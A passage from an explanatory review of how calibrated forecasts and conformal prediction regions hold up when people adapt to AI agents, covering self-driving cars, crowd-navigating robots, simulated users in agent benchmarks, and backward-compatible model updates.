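The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it also covers people who react to the agent. When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero the region is unlimited and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ can never fall far below zero, and for a similar reason it can never rise far above 1. Adding up all the updates then gives

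$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With $\alpha_1$ at 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so the miss rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after about 18,000 cases.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream. A method that draws an unlimited region nine times and an empty one the tenth time would meet a 90% coverage target exactly and be useless. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a method could also meet that target while missing every child and no adults. A car that has to avoid an unlimited region has nowhere to go, which is the freezing robot problem again.

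People could also exploit the update. One miss widens the region by as much as nine hits narrow it, so someone who benefits from a cautious car only has to do something unexpected occasionally.

### Coverage in simulated crowds

A robot crossing a crowd cannot wait 18,000 cases for its miss rate to settle. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) measures coverage within single trips. In its simulations, a robot crossed a 12-meter square containing 20 people. In one test, 11 or 12 of them crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 meters per second, faster than anyone had moved in training. The paper compares adaptive circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction where predictions have been worst. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives coverage and area for predictions one step ahead.

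| Time step | Circles | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88%, 0.10 m² | 88%, 0.09 m² |
| 40 | 52%, 1.07 m² | 74%, 0.56 m² |
| 80 | 91%, 2.06 m² | 90%, 0.45 m² |

The circles missed people almost half the time in the middle of the trip, and their coverage recovered only after they had grown to twenty times their original area. That recovery may be based on few cases, since the percentages reported at step 80 are all whole multiples of 1/58. The robot with ellipses collided in 21% of these tests, compared with 2% in familiar crowds. Li and colleagues also cap the size of the regions to let the robot keep moving, so the formal guarantee no longer applies.

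Designers also have to decide what a robot does when the regions leave it no path. In *CoCoNav* (2026), the robot checks its plan against the regions, tries a library of fallback actions if the plan fails, and brakes if those fail too.

In the crossing-flow test, the researchers imposed the change in behavior. Two other groups studied changes caused by the robot's own plan. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a robot makes a plan, simulates how people would react to it, measures the prediction errors in that simulation, and plans again with margins based on those errors. In tests with ten simulated people, the predicted regions contained a person's whole path over the next five steps 93% of the time, compared with 85% when the researchers had calibrated on crowds without a robot. Two adaptive versions reached 89% and 91%. The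 theoretical guarantee was 75%, so all four versions met it on average.

Higher coverage did not make the robot visibly safer. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 tests, compared with 99 when the calibration ignored the robot's presence. The test conditions were also favorable, because the same program controlled the people in the tests and in the robot's own simulations. Huang and colleagues expect real people to be harder to simulate.

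Their formal guarantee holds only if the repeated planning settles on a plan, and it weakens quickly in a crowd. With $N$ people, $K$ steps and a miss rate of $\alpha$ for each prediction, the chance of avoiding everyone is at least

$$1 - \alpha N K$$

For ten people, five steps and the paper's 5% miss rate, the bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee would require a miss rate of 0.2%.

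Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address what they call a chicken-and-egg problem. The car's plan depends on how much room it must leave a pedestrian, and the room she needs depends on the plan. Their method starts with a very cautious plan, observes how people respond, and reduces the safety radius in steps, with an allowance for how people might respond to the next plan. If $r$ is the current radius, $q$ the radius that would have been enough under the current plan, and $\kappa$ a limit on how strongly the necessary radius responds to a change in the one used, the next radius satisfies

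$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r|$$

With $r$ at 2 meters, $q$ at 1 meter and $\kappa$ at 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 meters. A method that ignored people's response would set it to 1 meter.

In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the method kept coverage at its 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 meters. Coverage under three simpler rules fell to nearly zero. One rule recalibrated after every plan but made no allowance for the next plan, and its coverage recovered once the plans stopped changing, unlike that of the two rules that never recalibrated. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, coverage did not collapse under any rule, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behavior when the plan changed.

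The car simulation is strong evidence that ignoring the pedestrian's response can ruin coverage, but weaker evidence that doing so is dangerous. A fixed formula always pushed the pedestrian away from the car, so she could leave the predicted region by moving to safety. The guarantee holds only if the starting radius is safe and small changes in the plan cause only small changes in behavior, but a real pedestrian may switch abruptly between going and waiting. The simulated pedestrian responded only to the current plan, so she never formed habits.

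### The price of feedback

Even when behavior settles, feedback makes reliable coverage more expensive. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage on the behavior that a performatively stable model causes. They measure the strength of feedback with a number $L$, which is 0.7 at the pedestrian crossing. If $L$ is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly

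$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}$$

This is 4 when $L$ is 0.5, about 11 at the crossing, and 100 when $L$ is 0.9.

If 11% of people at the crossing would step out regardless of the forecast, instead of 10%, the stable share is 36.7% instead of 33.3%. Feedback turns a one-point error into a 3.3-point error. For the same accuracy, engineers therefore have to measure behavior 3.3 times as precisely, which takes about 11 times as much data.

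If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both 90% coverage and informative sets in every case. The proof compares two crossings that look almost identical. The share of people who step out is always slightly above the forecast at the first crossing and slightly below it at the second, so the only stable forecast is close to 100% at the first and close to 0% at the second. An informative prediction set would have to be "steps out" at the first and "waits" at the second. For any amount of data, the crossings can be so similar that the engineers cannot tell which one they have, so the only safe prediction is "either". This is a worst case, and many situations with strong feedback may be easier.

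Perdomo's result still holds in these situations because it concerns probabilities. A 50% forecast can be perfectly calibrated, but a prediction set that must contain the outcome 90% of the time would then have to include both outcomes.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a test with real credit records and simulated gaming. As gaming increased, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell well below 90%. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to the target but made the intervals much wider. The guarantee again holds only on average over everyone, not for any particular group. When feedback is very strong, more data will not help, so the researchers recommend limiting how much the prediction affects decisions.

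### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Calibrated probabilities let an agent weigh risks against the drawbacks of avoiding them, and people who see these probabilities do not have to learn to correct for overconfidence. But, like the economic models that Lucas criticized, the probabilities do not show how people would respond if the agent acted differently.

Suppose that at the four-way stop, 40% of drivers now enter without pausing because the car always waits, and a retrained model correctly predicts 40%. Waiting delays the car by three seconds. Going first causes no delay if the other driver pauses and a ten-second delay if both enter. The car calculates an expected delay of four seconds for going first, so it waits. If it regularly took its turn, however, drivers might return to entering without pausing only 10% of the time, and going first would then delay the car by one second on average.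 The 40% forecast stays calibrated as long as the car keeps waiting, so checking the forecast's accuracy won't show that the car is making a poor choice.

The alternative is to forecast what people will do under each action. Perdomo describes earlier work by Kim and Perdomo (2023) that does this when the agent has a small, fixed set of decisions. Their method learns a model of the outcomes under each decision, which makes it possible to find the optimal predictor and not just a stable one. To collect the data, the car would sometimes have to go first, and drivers who saw this would begin to change what they expect.

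## Testing agents with people who keep adapting

Before a company changes its self-driving car to take its turn at four-way stops, it has to test the change. At first, 40% of drivers would still enter without pausing, so the car would lose more time by taking its turn than by waiting. Taking its turn would save time only after drivers had learned to expect this, so a test that ended earlier would lead the company to reject the better policy.

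### Simulated drivers

The simplest way to simulate traffic is log replay, in which each vehicle repeats the path that a real one took in a recording. The movements are realistic, but the replayed drivers can't respond to the car under test. If that car goes first at a junction where the recorded car waited, a replayed driver may hit it, where a real driver might have braked in time. Log replay can also hide a crash, which is more dangerous, because a replayed driver who braked in the recording will brake again however badly the tested car behaves. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, conclude that such a test cannot meaningfully assess how a car interacts with people.

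Reactive simulated drivers follow a formula or a trained model. The intelligent driver model, for example, sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Scarì and colleagues say that simple models like this misrepresent human drivers. Even a perfect model of the recorded drivers would respond only as people did when the recordings were made. At the four-way stop, its simulated drivers might brake when they saw the car move, but on the thousandth encounter 40% of them would still enter without pausing.

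According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, mainstream traffic simulators still rely mostly on rule-based drivers or log replay. Newer research methods often either treat every vehicle as human-like or plan only for the automated car and ignore how people adapt to it. The survey calls co-adaptation the "critical missing ingredient". Adding it would require long-run data from traffic with different shares of automated vehicles, which researchers still lack.

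The way researchers score simulated drivers can even discourage adaptation. The survey describes a public Waymo challenge that scores simulated traffic by how likely the simulation is to produce the recorded behavior. A simulated driver that had learned to push ahead of a yielding car would lose points if the recorded drivers had not yet learned to do this, even if real drivers have since.

One remedy the survey discusses is to give simulated drivers a level of trust that changes with experience. A driver who has seen an automated car drive smoothly would follow it closely, while one who has seen it stop abruptly would keep more distance and regain trust slowly. So far, researchers have fitted such models mostly to data from simulator studies. The survey also suggests that companies use real automated cars to deliberately test how people respond.

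Tests with human drivers are usually too short to show how people keep adapting. Scarì and colleagues found that engineers who build cars that respond to drivers mostly test them on simulated people, while researchers who study drivers mostly use pre-programmed cars that cannot respond. In one of the most comprehensive exceptions they found, 24 people each met the responsive car in only three trials.

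### Human proxies in cooperative games

Builders of cooperative agents often test them with human proxies, simulated partners that stand in for people, and can use these tests to identify the best agent. Kang and colleagues compared seven training methods in Overcooked, and the same method did best in all five kitchens with both proxies and real people. Results with proxies and people agreed less closely in the 2019 Overcooked experiment, where the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with a proxy.

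Neither comparison gave people much time to learn one agent's habits. Kang and colleagues' 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, but they played with an agent from each method only once per kitchen, and each method's agents came from five different training runs.

A longer test could reverse a ranking. The agent that keeps to the direct route falls 15 seconds behind a more accommodating agent over the first three soups, then gains two seconds per soup once the person keeps clear, so it takes the lead on the eleventh. The accommodating agent would always rank higher in a test with a proxy that never learns, and it would also rank higher in a test with real people that stopped after ten soups.

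### Simulated customers

Developers of agents that talk to people often have a second language model play the user. Two research teams compared such simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight booking within an airline's rules.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulators tended to volunteer all the necessary details at once and rarely complained. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

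The researchers combined behavior, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial, instructing one simulator to act more like the real customers made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

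The success rates come from an automatic check, but the customers considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The human study used only one agent, so it can't show whether testing with simulated users would rank two agents in the wrong order. If every agent looked 14 points better with simulated users, their ranking would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking changes.

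Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulated user moved an agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from 0% to 100% success with a simulated user, so the agent's average success rate in simulation was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

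That small difference results from larger errors in opposite directions that partly offset each other. The errors averaged 15.1 percentage points across the levels. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of just five simulated runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often.

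Both studies measured people who had little experience with the agent. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant four tasks. A regular customer might learn over several months that an agent offers a refund after the third complaint, and start complaining three times. Even a simulated customer with realistic manners can't learn this if it starts every conversation with only a task description.

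### Updates that break what people have learned

People's knowledge of an agent can also become outdated when the agent improves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. Over a year, she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks for errors.

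Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x,h_1(x))\,A(x,h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x,h_1(x))}$$

Here $h_1$ is the old version, $h_2$ is the new one, and $A$ is 1 if the recommendation for case $x$ is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, the doctor's old version is right for 950 and the new version is wrong for 20. If all 20 errors are among those 950 patients, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. If they are all among the 50 that the old version got wrong, the score is 1.

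A score of 0.98 doesn't rule out harm, because it counts every patient equally, whether or not the doctor relied on the system for that patient. Bansal and colleagues also define a version of compatibility that counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the system, but to use it a developer has to know what each user believes.

In one experiment, online workers checked objects for defects with help from an AI. They earned four cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also solve the problem themselves, but earned nothing for it. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, its accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, while another group faced new errors.

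The table shows how much a worker who had fully learned the old pattern could lose under these payoffs. It gives earnings per 100 objects and assumes that the incompatible update fixes all the old errors and makes 15 new ones, for a compatibility score of 65/80, or 0.81.

| | With the old habits | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No update (80% accurate) | $3.20 | No change |
| Compatible update (85%) | $3.20 | $3.40 |
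| Incompatible update (85%) | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, someone who knew nothing about the AI and accepted every answer would earn $1.00, five times as much as the experienced worker. If relearning took 50 objects, the experienced worker would lose $1.50 and need another 750 objects to earn it back.

In the experiment, workers did worse with the more accurate but incompatible AI than with no update, while the compatible update helped them. The test ended 75 objects after the update, too early to show whether workers would eventually have benefited from the extra accuracy. The penalty for accepting a wrong answer was deliberately high, so the harm from an incompatible update would be smaller where mistakes matter less.

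Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. When Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 for predictions of reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. This was a harsh comparison, since few companies would deploy a model trained on 200 examples. Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

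$$L_c = L + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,L$$

The added term applies only where the old version gave the right answer $y$, so with $\lambda$ at 1, the new model's errors on those cases count double. Compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but further increases made the new model noticeably less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method to individual users.

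Later work has found the same problem in language models. A negative flip is a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure the rate of these flips as a share of the old version's correct answers, which equals $1-C$. In one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. No warning sign predicted the flips reliably across all tasks and updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the search results that Llama 3 had judged correctly.

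Users may also rely on behavior they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that one GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write answers that readers could skim. Compliance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A user who had learned that the model formatted its answers well without instructions would have had no reason to include any.

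Developers can train the new model to imitate the old one, combine several models, or cap the rate of negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). They can also keep the old model and choose between the two models' answers case by case. But counting flips requires a right answer for every case, so it cannot measure the effect of making a car more assertive. Whether the car should go depends partly on what people expect it to do.

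### A test that would detect the failure

To measure those expectations, researchers need to watch the same people over time and separate what they learn about the agent from everything else that changes. Suppose drivers use a simulator once a week for twelve weeks, and regularly meet a car that always waits in a tie. The car's human model predicts that 10% of drivers will enter without pausing. The test might give these results:

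| Drivers | Entered without pausing, week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the car every week | 10% | 40% |
| Drove every week, first met the car in week 12 | Not measured | 15% |

The 40% is unlikely to be a reaction to novelty, which should have faded over the repeated sessions. But the sessions take three months, and people who dislike the car may drop out, leaving a group unusually well suited to it. Comparing people only with their own earlier sessions reduces this problem. For simple games, McDonald and Gonzalez have made repeated sessions easier to run with free software that runs experiments in a web browser, matches players, collects data and compensates for slow connections.

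The second group of drivers is new to the car but not to the simulator. Their 15% suggests that five of the 30 extra percentage points come from practice or outside events, and the other 25 from experience with the car. Without their eleven weeks of ordinary driving, they would differ from the first group in practice as well as in experience with the car. This control group roughly doubles the cost of the study, and people who have never used the agent become hard to find once it is common.

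On real streets, a company could introduce its cars one district at a time, in random order, and send the same test car through every district for one day a month. A new speed limit or a news story would affect the whole city, so it could not explain a difference between districts with and without the cars. However, staggering the launch delays revenue, a city has few districts to compare, and drivers cross between them. If a fifth of drivers in an unserved district have already learned the car's habits elsewhere, 16% of drivers there will enter without pausing instead of 10%, and a true effect of 30 points will look like 24.

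The company should also check calibration separately for people with different amounts of experience. In week 12, the car's forecast is 30 points too low for experienced drivers and five points too low for newcomers. If only one encounter in ten involves an experienced driver, the overall rate is 17.5% and the forecast appears only 7.5 points too low. Retraining on all encounters together would raise the forecast to 17.5%, still far too low for experienced drivers and now slightly too high for newcomers.

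Measuring these rates to within three to five percentage points would take about 400 independent encounters at each level of experience. Privacy is a bigger problem than sample size, because the company has to know how often each person has met its agent. An app can count sessions by account, but a car would have to recognize individual drivers or their license plates.

To measure how well drivers predict the car, researchers could ask some of them, just before an encounter, how likely it is to wait, and check those answers for calibration too. They should ask only some drivers, because the question may make people think about the car more than they otherwise would.

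Finally, after week 12, half of the experienced drivers and a group new to both cars would meet a car that looks the same but takes its turn. If the experienced drivers kept pushing ahead and the newcomers did not, the likely cause would be what the experienced drivers had learned about the old car, not a general boldness from weeks in the simulator. The experienced drivers who stayed with the old car would show whether anything else had changed that week. The company could use the time the switched drivers took to adjust to estimate how long the risky period after a real update might last.

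This switch deliberately causes mistakes, so it belongs in a simulator or in software where errors do little harm. But people who know that a crash can't hurt them may push ahead for longer than they would on a street. The pedestrians who valued avoiding a very slow vehicle at only three seconds did this.
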